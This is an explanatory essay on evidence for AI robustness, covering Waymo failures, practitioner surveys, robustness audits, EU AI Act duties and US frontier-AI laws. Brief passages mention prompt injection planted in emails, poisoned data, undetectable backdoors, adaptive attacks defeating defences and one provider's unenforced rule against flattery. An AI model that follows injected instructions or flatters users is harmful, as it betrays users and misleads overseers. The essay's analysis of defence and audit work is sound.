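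Another Waymo update may have failed in a similar way. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a federal inquiry into cars that passed stopped school buses. Most of these violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed a remedy. In both cases, Waymo had a plausible diagnosis and a finished update, but could tell whether the update worked only after further driving.

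*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million driverless miles. This average does not contradict the regulator. If one mile in 10,000 passes through freeway construction and the crash risk there is ten times the usual level, the overall crash rate rises by less than 0.1%, even though the workers beside the road face the tenfold risk. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that Waymo's software changes constantly, so older versions drove many of those miles.

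### Why published cases cannot give a frequency

A single well-documented case can prove that a check is not sufficient. Anthropic tested its brevity instruction for weeks without finding a problem, so a clean result from similar tests should offer little reassurance. Cases can also reveal causes that an experimenter would be unlikely to think of, such as removing an old workaround that was hiding a different bug.

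They cannot show how common such failures are. The number of published cases is roughly

number of failures × share that somebody notices × share of those that somebody publishes.

The case reports don't show how many failures occurred, because they don't give the share of failures that operators notice or the share of noticed failures that operators publish. Ten published cases could come from 20 failures if operators notice all of them and publish half, or from 1,000 failures if operators notice a tenth and publish a tenth of those.

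Anthropic's faults are prominent here because the company described them in detail, which it says it does not usually do. A provider with worse service and no public reports would not appear. A customer who chose the provider with the fewest published failures could easily end up with the most secretive one.

Whether a failure gets reported also depends on its kind. Users notice Thai characters in an English answer at once, but they could take months to notice that an assistant's summaries leave out slightly more facts. Prompt injection cases often come from researchers who study well-known products and publish after the flaw is fixed. Victims may never learn of an attack, and those who do may prefer not to disclose it. Counting user complaints would not fill these gaps, because many complaints turn out to be unfounded.

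Driverless cars are a useful comparison because US companies generally have to report their crashes, but the raw counts can mislead because they don't account for miles driven. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California that year up to 19 November, or 94%. If Waymo also drove 94% of the driverless miles, its crash rate would equal the industry average.

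Calculating a crash rate requires mileage, which companies do not have to disclose. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which could calculate a rate for Waymo because the company voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police than human drivers in the same areas. The researchers also had to decide which crashes to count, since only an estimated 22% of 736 reported crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. A comparable estimate for email assistants would require the number of messages each assistant handled and the same definition of failure for all providers.

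## What surveys of practitioners show about monitoring and auditing

Although published cases cannot show how common failures are, a survey of randomly chosen organisations can show how many report taking precautions. The best recent figure is from Britain, where about a quarter of businesses that use or are considering AI report having security practices for its risks. Most other surveys are small, or measure what practitioners approve of rather than what they do.

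### What British businesses report about AI security

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), included questions about AI use for the first time. The polling company Ipsos drew a random sample of businesses and interviewed 2,112 of them between August and December 2025, almost all by telephone. In each business, it asked for the person with the most responsibility for cyber security.

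Of all businesses, 21% had adopted AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Ipsos asked this group, and a similar group of charities, about their security practices for the risks of AI:

| Security practices for AI risks | Businesses | Charities |
|---|---|---|
| In place | 24% | 27% |
| Planned within 12 months | 38% | 37% |
| No plans | 31% | 28% |

The 24% includes firms that had not yet started using AI, so the share among actual users could be higher. The firms with such practices make up about 7.4% of all businesses. Even if all of them already used AI, they would be only about 35% of the businesses that had adopted it.

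The share with defences against prompt injection or poisoned data is probably much lower. A law office could truthfully answer yes because it forbids staff to paste client files into a chatbot. DSIT also warns that respondents may give answers that make them look good. Only 13% of businesses had carried out penetration testing, where testers try to break into any of the organisation's systems, in the previous year, so testing AI systems with adaptive attacks is probably rare outside the companies that develop them.

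The response rate was 7%, or 13% after adjustment for unusable and ineligible contacts. Ipsos weighted the answers by firm size, sector and region, but this cannot correct the result if firms with poor security refuse to take part more often than similar firms with good security. The survey also mostly describes small firms, since 81% of British businesses with employees have fewer than ten. It covers offices like the one with the email assistant, but leaves out public bodies such as NHS hospitals.

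TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* reports a Check Point survey in which 56% had no formal security testing for generative AI applications or tested them only occasionally. This does not conflict with the British figure, because the surveys asked different questions. Check Point sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps.

Academic surveys of AI security can be far smaller. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. They conclude that people with a security background worry more about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning makes no such difference. The evidence for that contrast is weak. The p-value was 0.035 for one measure of security background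 and 0.056 for one measure of machine-learning background, and with only 12 people, a single different answer could move either result across the usual threshold of 0.05.

Kakkad and colleagues also summarise larger, earlier interview studies. One covered 28 organisations and found that most of their machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure these systems. Another, with 72 participants, found low awareness of security and privacy threats. Their findings are consistent, but the studies are too old to show what such teams know now.

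### Monitoring in publications and in one chatbot project

The broadest recent evidence on monitoring is a review of publications, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), which covers 100 academic studies and 36 other sources, such as blogs and white papers. It found that drift and model performance receive much more attention, and have more mature tools, than the responsible use of AI, including fairness. Operators have few automated tools they can adapt to their own systems, and the literature often overlooks the difficulties practitioners face.

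This does not show how many organisations monitor their models, because a hospital with an excellent monitor may never write about it, and a company that sells monitoring software has good reason to publish often. The imbalance could still affect practice, since an operator who follows the literature may track overall performance and miss a sharp decline in one group of patients.

*Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems* (Scaramuzza, 2025) describes a European technology lab that built a chatbot for education and entertainment, using a language model that looks up documents before it answers. The model's answers were inconsistent, so the developers repeated their tests and ran extensive benchmarks, which took a lot of expertise and money. They still did not know when performance was "good enough".

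Ordinary software tests require the same correct result every time, which does not suit a chatbot. If each answer has a 90% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, all 20 tests in a set will pass only 12% of the time. Developers could instead require at least 85 acceptable answers out of 100. A chatbot with a true rate of 90% would then pass 96% of the time, and one with a rate of 80% would pass 13% of the time. Someone must first decide that 90% is acceptable and 80% is not, because testing cannot settle that question.

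When Scaramuzza surveyed the project's engineers and developers, they said they found it hard to measure reliability accurately. Asked which research had shaped their understanding of reliability, they mentioned general areas but no particular paper. The survey covered one project and an unstated number of respondents, so it illustrates a gap between research and practice but does not show how wide the gap is.

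### From a test result to a robustness claim

The lab's missing decision is one part of what auditors call a robustness claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a statement that a particular system will keep behaving acceptably under stated conditions, with a criterion for what counts as acceptable. A test result shows only what happened in one test. The auditor judges whether the test results and other evidence support the claim.

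A claim for the hospital model could be:

> Version 4 of the risk model and the software that supplies its data will keep a calibration slope between 0.8 and 1.2, and an AUROC no more than 0.05 below its level at release, for adult inpatients at this hospital when up to 20% of lactate results are missing at the time of prediction.

Suppose the developers report that AUROC fell by only 0.03 when they removed a random 20% of lactate results. The report may be correct, but it covers only half the claim. In the earlier example, with the same share of results missing, the calibration slope fell to 0.76, so the claim would be false.

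The pattern of missing results matters too. Suppose the model again treats missing results as normal, but they all belong to patients with raised lactate, perhaps because the laboratory repeats unusual measurements before releasing them. The slope then falls to 0.62 and AUROC drops by 0.06, which breaks both limits. A test that removes results at random would not reveal this. The hospital should either specify the pattern in its claim or test the worst one it expects.

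The auditor also needs data from enough patients. With 1,000 patients, of whom 200 deteriorate, an estimated slope of 0.76 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.0, so the auditor could not tell from one month of admissions whether the model met the limit of 0.8.

Owotogbe and colleagues list the kinds of records an audit needs. For this claim, they would include:

| Evidence | What the auditor would check |
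|---|---|
| Versions and settings of the model and its data software | Whether the hospital uses the system that the developers tested |
| Sources and processing history of the test data | Who could have altered the records, and which patients are absent |
| Test method and complete results | Whether the simulated gaps resemble real ones |
| Logs of inputs, scores, errors and alerts | How often results are missing in daily use |
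| Incidents and changes since the test | Whether the old result still applies |
| Components from outside suppliers | Which parts the auditor could not examine |

The hospital would also have to supply patients' outcomes and a record of who received early treatment, since treatment changes the outcomes. It would have to keep all this data for longer than the 30 days that proved too short in the chest X-ray study.

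### What auditors can learn from different kinds of access

An auditor who can only query a system has black-box access. For the hospital model, the auditor could invent a patient and submit the record three times, with lactate normal, raised and missing. If the missing and normal results produce the same score, the software probably fills gaps with normal values. This test takes only minutes, but queries with invented patients cannot show how often results are missing or whether real patients' risks match their scores. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such queries also cannot rule out a backdoor.

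With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's parameters and intermediate calculations. In a simple model, the parameters show how much weight lactate receives. In a neural network, the auditor can use the parameters to search efficiently for small input changes that greatly alter the score. The auditor might also find that the model relies on something irrelevant, such as which machine analysed the blood. Inspecting the model would not reveal that the laboratory's software sends the wrong units, because that fault is outside the model.

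Auditors can learn things from development records that they cannot learn from the finished model. Owotogbe and colleagues call access to code, documentation, data and internal test results "outside-the-box access". With it, an auditor can find out whether patients in the test data were also in the training data, which would inflate the results. The records may also show how many versions the developers tried. Suppose they tested ten versions on separate samples, and every version had a true AUROC of 0.80 and a typical chance error of 0.02. The best result would average about 0.83, so an auditor who saw only that result would overestimate the model.

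Records of changes can help explain failures, for example by linking a rise in complaints to a server change on the same day. But records can be incomplete or wrong, so an auditor should check important entries against the running system.

Access is most limited when part of a system belongs to another company. The law office can show an auditor its system prompt and email rules, but not the hosted model's parameters or training data. The auditor could still conclude that the office's software blocks messages to unknown addresses, but would not be justified in concluding that the model contains no backdoor. Owotogbe and colleagues advise auditors to identify such outside components, consider how a failure or change in them would affect the system, and state how limited access restricts what they can conclude.

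Few businesses seem ready to provide the information this requires. In the British survey, DSIT found that only 15% had formally reviewed the cyber security risks from their immediate suppliers, and 6% had reviewed those from their wider supply chain. Large businesses did better, at 48% and 24%.

### What 128 practitioners thought of the requirements

The advice on outside components is one of 44 requirements for robustness audits that Owotogbe and colleagues propose. They searched for studies published between 2019 and February 2026, kept 74 of 2,890 records and derived 43 requirements from those 74. In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated each of the 43 from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They agreed in 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings, were neutral in 12.9% and disagreed in 5.9%.

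| Requirement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Make audit tools compatible with the system's infrastructure | 88.3% |
| Check the quality of the data | 87.5% |
| Document risks, evidence and conclusions | 86.7% |
| Log the evidence needed to diagnose failures | 84.4% |
| Define what the auditor may access | 79.7% |
| Include an independent review | 75.8% |
| Involve people according to their exposure to the risk | 71.9% |

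Respondents seem to have supported routine engineering work more strongly than scrutiny by outsiders. Owotogbe and colleagues classify 41 of the 43 requirements as "strongly supported", which required at least 75% agreement. Independent review would have missed that threshold if two of the 97 people who agreed with it had chosen "neutral" instead.

The 44th requirement, on outside components, came from two respondents' comments after the researchers had written the questionnaire, so nobody rated it. The researchers then reread their 74 studies and found support for it. They had missed this important subject on their first reading, so they may have missed others. Their search also required words such as "interview" or "survey", which they acknowledge may have excluded relevant technical work.

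The respondents were mostly inexperienced. The researchers invited 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn, received 143 replies and excluded 15. Of the remaining 128 respondents, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and about 81% had at most three years' experience of assessing or auditing robustness. Only 42 reported having taken part in such an audit or assessment, and 29 had monitored robustness after deployment. The auditing and consulting firm Deloitte partly funded the study but, according to the researchers, had no role in its design or analysis.

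Even a perfect sample would show only what practitioners think audits should include. People can easily agree that records should be complete when they give up nothing by agreeing. Respondents to the questionnaire did not have to choose between better logs and an earlier release, or report whether their own employers kept such logs. Practice can differ widely from principle. OpenAI, for example, had a rule against flattery, but no release test enforced it.

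Firms can also follow a sensible requirement and still have failures, as Anthropic did despite regular evaluations and gradual releases. Owotogbe and colleagues accept that their survey does not show that the requirements improve audits or make systems more robust. Some respondents also warned that applying every requirement to every system would overburden low-risk ones.

To find out whether audits prevent failures, researchers would have to compare similar systems with and without them. If 10% of unaudited systems had a serious failure each year and audits halved that rate, a study would need about 435 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers would also have to look equally hard for failures in both groups, because auditors may discover problems that would otherwise go unnoticed, making audited systems look worse.

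Owotogbe and colleagues suggest having several auditors assess the same system independently, which is a cheaper first step. If two auditors disagreed about whether the hospital model met its claim, at least one would be wrong, and the hospital could compare their evidence to find out why.

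## How law turns robustness measures into accountability

Auditors can examine only records that someone has kept. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, will make many of these records compulsory. It will also require companies to monitor high-risk systems after selling them, fix faults and report serious harm.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 contains the Act's rules on manipulation and loss of accuracy. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform "consistently" in those respects throughout its life cycle. The system's instructions must state how accurate it is and by which measure (European Commission, *Article 15*, official online edition).

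Article 15 uses robustness to cover errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, such as late laboratory results, and cybersecurity to cover deliberate attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change what the system does. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components and adversarial inputs. The article does not name prompt injection, but instructions planted in an email seem to fit its description of inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

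A system that keeps learning in use also needs safeguards against feedback loops, in which its own biased outputs influence its later inputs. An assistant that learns from its own labels would be a clear case. The hospital model is a less clear case, because its developers might retrain it only once a year, on data from patients whom doctors treated early because of its warnings. Nolte, Rateike and Finck argue in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that even a model that does not learn in use may need such safeguards, since a loop can still reduce its accuracy.

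Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, as many medical devices do. Some uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, can also make a system high-risk. The hospital model would normally count as a medical device. Article 15 would normally not cover the law office's email assistant, although strangers can attack it far more easily than the hospital model. Separate rules require adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, but an assistant built on a well-tested model can still be insecure.

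### Later dates, older systems and fines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety laws, such as the hospital model. The postponement does not mention the separate chapter that contains the articles on monitoring after sale and incident reports. But those articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems start on the same later dates.

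Many older systems will be exempt from the requirements for longer. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

This exemption could discourage companies from maintaining models that decay. A company that redesigns an ageing hospital model to restore its accuracy may lose the exemption, which it would keep by leaving the model alone. The regulation does not settle whether retraining on newer patients counts as a significant change of design. If it does, companies that retrain their models will face the new duties before those that let them decay.

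Providers and deployers that breach their main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Article 99*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision. Giving authorities misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. The Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7%, are for prohibited uses of AI, not poor robustness.

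A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore pay up to €30 million for breaching Article 15. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two limits applies, so a firm with a turnover of €4 million would pay at most €120,000. Each country decides whether and how much to fine its public bodies, which may include hospitals.

### Duties of providers and deployers

If a company develops the hospital model and sells it to a hospital, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Their duties overlap, but the provider has more. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains most of the provider's duties, and the European Commission's *Article 26* contains the deployer's.

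| Task | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | Design and test the system, and state its limits in the instructions | Follow the instructions and supply suitable data, where it controls the data |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use | Watch the system in use and pass relevant information to the provider |
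| Faults | Repair, disable, withdraw or recall the system, and tell customers | Stop using a system that may pose a risk, and tell the provider and the authority |
| Serious incidents | Investigate and report to the authority | Tell the provider at once, then the authority |

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider's monitoring to be active and systematic, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. The provider needs its customers' help. A hospital, for example, holds the records of its patients' outcomes, so a sensible contract would specify which outcomes it sends the provider, how often and in what form.

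A hospital that substantially modifies the model can become its provider and take on a provider's longer list of duties. Fitting two recalibration numbers to local patients might not count as a substantial modification if the company planned for it, but retraining the whole model probably would.

Providers find it harder to meet their responsibilities when they build on another company's model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with an Italian bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for developers of recruitment software. In their example, the software uses a hosted language model to read CVs and score applicants. The software company is responsible for compliance, but much of the evidence it needs about the language model belongs to another company.

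The Act requires the two to agree in writing on information, technical access and other help, and the 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule. The agreement could require notice of every model change, which would help with the unannounced changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected. It may do less for a small software firm, which can hardly negotiate a large AI company's standard terms.

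### A drift alert in the hospital model

Suppose the company first sells the hospital model in September 2028. In March 2029 the hospital's laboratory changes its software, and one lactate result in five starts arriving too late for the model, which treats missing results as normal. A patient whose raised lactate result arrives late scores 10% instead of 30%, below the 20% at which the ward calls a doctor. With 1,000 admissions a month, half of them with raised lactate, this happens to about 25 patients a week. After a week, the hospital's monitor raises an alert about the missing results.

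Staff start with the log. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It doesn't specify exactly what a medical model must record, because its only detailed list is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging each prediction with its context and giving every dataset an identifier. If the hospital's log held only the 10% score, and not the fact that the lactate result was missing, nobody could later explain the error.

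*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight, which even a complete log of inputs and outputs does not capture. In this case, the hospital would also need to know whether a nurse saw the low score, doubted it and called a doctor anyway.

The investigation then has to divide responsibility. The hospital controls the laboratory data, so it must make sure the data suits the model. The company had to design software that tolerates faults in its environment, and to list any foreseeable circumstances that reduce accuracy in the instructions. If the instructions warned against using scores without a lactate result, the hospital was probably at fault for doing so. If they did not mention missing results, most of the blame would shift to the company.

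Once the hospital has reason to think the model may endanger patients even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the model and inform the company and the authority. The ward therefore needs a manual procedure ready. The company must correct the fault, perhaps by making the software show no score when lactate is missing, and warn its other customers. It should save a copy of the faulty version before changing it. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

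A drift alert alone does not require an incident report under the AI Act. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in a draft guide from the European Commission (2025), covers malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to certain kinds of harm, such as death or serious damage to health. Providers normally have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but 10 days if someone has died and two days if there is a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. *AI Act Incident Notification* warns that authorities may find it hard to apply the threshold uniformly. If a patient dies, for example, one authority might decide that a late laboratory result caused the death, while another might decide that the model indirectly caused it.

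For medical devices, the AI Act limits these reports to breaches of fundamental rights, for example if the model's errors amounted to discrimination against an ethnic group. The company would report a patient's injury under the EU's Medical Device Regulation instead. That law is stricter in one respect. It also covers malfunctions that might have led to serious harm, so the company might have to report the lactate fault even if every patient recovered.

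| Record | What a regulator could establish | What an injured patient could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Log of inputs, scores and model versions | How many patients received low scores in error, and since when | That her score would have been 30% with the lactate result |
| Investigation file | Whether the laboratory connection, the model's software or both were at fault | Whether to claim against the hospital or the company |
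| Record of the correction | Whether the new version handles the same patients properly | Whether the company already knew of the fault from another hospital |
| Incident report | Whether the company met its deadline, and whether other hospitals reported the same fault | When the company learned of the harm and what cause it gave |

Even perfect records might not prove that the fault injured her. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that early treatment lowers the risk of deterioration from 30% to 15% and never causes deterioration. Of every 30 untreated patients who deteriorate, treatment would have saved 15. The chance that it would have saved her is therefore exactly 50%, which would not satisfy a court that requires causation to be more likely than not. Her doctors' notes might make her case stronger or weaker than average.

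She also has no general right under the AI Act to see these records. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* quotes the provision that lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account. The Act's right to an explanation of a decision covers listed uses such as recruitment, but not medical devices like this one. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive would help her more, because it lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if her claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. The Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

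The six-month minimum for logs is short for this purpose. A patient may take longer than that to find a lawyer, and a hospital may take longer to notice that its model's performance has declined. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, but this describes the system in general and does not include an individual patient's score. The Act requires logs to be kept for a period "appropriate" to the system's purpose, which could mean years for a hospital model, but a hospital that deletes them after six months might argue that it met the stated minimum.

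### What "appropriate" and "consistent" mean

Article 15 does not specify how accurate the hospital model must be or how far its accuracy may fall. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act does not define "consistent" performance or "life cycle", and that it requires an "appropriate" level of robustness in one paragraph and a system "as resilient as possible" in another. They read the second phrase as explaining the first. Since other articles allow some remaining risk and require developers to balance their measures, "as resilient as possible" cannot mean that developers must take every possible measure.

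They also conclude that the standard for accidental faults is slightly higher than for attacks, because a provider has more control over faults. This conclusion fits the wording, but the reason is not always convincing. The company that sells the hospital model has no control over the laboratory's software, but it can choose which contractors prepare its training data.

The distinction between faults and attacks also depends on intent, which is often unknown at first. A group of incorrect training records is a robustness problem if a clerk made a mistake and a cybersecurity problem if a contractor introduced the errors on purpose. The hospital needs to act before anybody knows which happened, so a provider would be wise to prepare one procedure for both.

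Nolte and colleagues suggest treating low variance in a performance measure over time as a possible sign of consistency. But variance ignores the order of the results. Calibration slopes of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in four successive months have the same variance as 0.8, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.9, but only the first series shows a steady decline. Variance also ignores the level of performance, so a model that is equally bad every month has zero variance. A better test would set a minimum level of performance and a maximum fall from the level at release.

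Whether a system counts as consistent can depend on which measure its provider declares. A provider that declared only AUROC could have called Kopanitsa's intensive-care system consistent in its first six months, although its calibration had already worsened. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under some measures than others, and want standards to guide the choice of measure.

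Article 15 also applies to whole systems, whereas most research tests models. Nolte and colleagues recommend assessing each component and then combining the results. That could miss the earlier fault in which a laboratory changed its units for blood glucose. The laboratory's software reported the right value, and the model handled its expected units correctly, but together they produced wrong scores. A provider therefore needs to test the components together as well as separately.

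### Technical standards are late

Technical standards are supposed to settle many of these questions. In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act, including on robustness and cybersecurity, by 30 April 2025. If a provider follows a standard the Commission has accepted, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The provider can choose another method, but must then show that it is good enough.

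The standards were not ready by that deadline. In July 2026, the European Union cited this delay, and delays in setting up national authorities, as reasons for postponing the high-risk requirements. Official guidance is late too. The Act called for guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish its draft until that September. Guidance on monitoring after sale, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027, which would give providers of recruitment software three months to use it before their duties begin.

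Systems that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products, can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but not the rest of it. The hospital model could not use this route because that law excludes medical devices. The Commission may also limit some AI Act duties for products whose own safety laws give equal protection, so the hospital model's exact duties could still change. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply.

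Standards can more easily specify how to measure performance than how good it must be. A standard could require monthly reports of both AUROC and calibration, with margins of error. It could hardly set one minimum for all medical models, because a missed case of sepsis and a missed skin rash have very different consequences, so each provider would have to justify its own limits in a robustness claim that an auditor could test.

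### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

A strict approval system can make decay worse if every repair needs a new application. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses this with predetermined change control plans. Under its final guidance of December 2024, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

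A plan for the hospital model might allow recalibration every three months, provided that the new slope is reliably between 0.8 and 1.2. Three months is a reasonable interval for a hospital that admits 1,000 patients a month, of whom 200 deteriorate. If the true slope were 1, one month of data would typically give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.74 to 1.26, which is too wide to pass. Three months of data would narrow it to about 0.85 to 1.15. The plan would not cover using the model on children.

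The EU similarly lets a provider describe planned changes in its first conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements before sale). The provider must then list these changes in the instructions. They do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require another assessment. The FDA decides on each plan itself, while in Europe the assessment of a medical device usually involves a notified body, a private or public organisation approved by a national authority.

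Advance approval works best for expected kinds of decay. It would let the company correct scores after a gradual change in patients, but would probably not have covered the lactate fault, which nobody foresaw. Recalibration would also have been the wrong response to that fault, because the corrected scores would have been wrong once the laboratory results arrived on time again. A good plan should therefore require staff to find the cause before they make any approved change.

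### Frontier-developer laws in three US states

California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. As The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires such reports within 72 hours. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

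Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. How much the auditors can find will depend on their access to models and internal records.

These laws target severe risks rather than ordinary accuracy. California's framework requirement concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model that materially helps somebody kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A hosted model that became slightly worse at summarising email could affect millions of people without coming near that threshold. A developer also would not have to report an assistant that leaked one client's contract. The hospital's patients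 and the law office would have to rely on medical-device rules, contracts, and consumer or data-protection law.

### Whether binding duties are worth their cost

Companies already have a commercial reason to make their products work. In its impact assessment, cited by Nolte and colleagues, the Commission acknowledged this for accuracy and robustness but argued that legal requirements would force substandard operators to improve. In Britain, only about a quarter of businesses using or considering AI reported having security practices for its risks, which gives some support to the concern about substandard operators.

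Binding reporting duties also make disclosure fairer, because a company that reports its failures openly is at less of a disadvantage when its rivals must do the same. Authorities can act on what they learn, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after repeated failures in closed lanes. The case for compulsory logs is even stronger when a patient is injured, because nobody can recreate missing records later.

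Cost is a serious objection, and the European Union concluded in 2026 that delays in standards and national procedures had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Much of the cost is the same however many customers a company has. If documentation and testing cost €100,000, a company with 200 hospital customers pays €500 for each, while a newcomer with two pays €50,000 for each. The Act already let small and medium-sized companies use simplified documentation, and the 2026 amendments extended this to slightly larger ones. Simplified documentation reduces these companies' disadvantage without excusing them from Article 15. Finished standards would probably help more, because each company would no longer have to work out what "appropriate" means.

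Another objection is that companies will produce paperwork without becoming more secure. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that most mid-sized companies have rules for keeping records, but often cannot prove that the rules cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. An inspector can test this cheaply by asking for a random sample of logs, a request that is much harder to satisfy with a policy document. If a hospital could not retrieve 10% of its patients' logs, asking for ten would reveal the problem 65% of the time, and asking for 30 would reveal it 96% of the time.

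Attack tests can also become a formality. A provider could report that only 1% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, even if an adaptive attacker broke almost every scenario, as happened with Fable 5.1. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recommends adaptive testing before release, then logging prompt injections and monitoring attack success rates in use. It suggests that public buyers and certification bodies could ask for this evidence. Article 15 does not specify adaptive tests, so whether a provider can pass with a fixed set will depend largely on the standards.

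Reporting duties can discourage companies from looking for faults. The 15-day limit starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of an incident, so one that monitors little will have less to report. The duty to monitor actively is meant to prevent this, but an authority must enforce it. The authority could compare similar hospitals and question those that never report anything, instead of treating a lack of reports as a sign of safety.

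Finally, detailed disclosure may help attackers. This is a good reason not to publish an unrepaired flaw or the exact threshold of a filter, but a weaker reason to withhold a defence's general design. Secrecy about the design of MELON, one such defence, did little to protect it from adaptive attacks. Incident reports under the EU Act go to authorities, which have duties of confidentiality, and California lets developers remove security-sensitive details from what they publish. But too much secrecy can leave other providers exposed, because attacks developed on one agent often work on others. An authority that receives a report of a new attack should warn other providers in confidence before the details become public.
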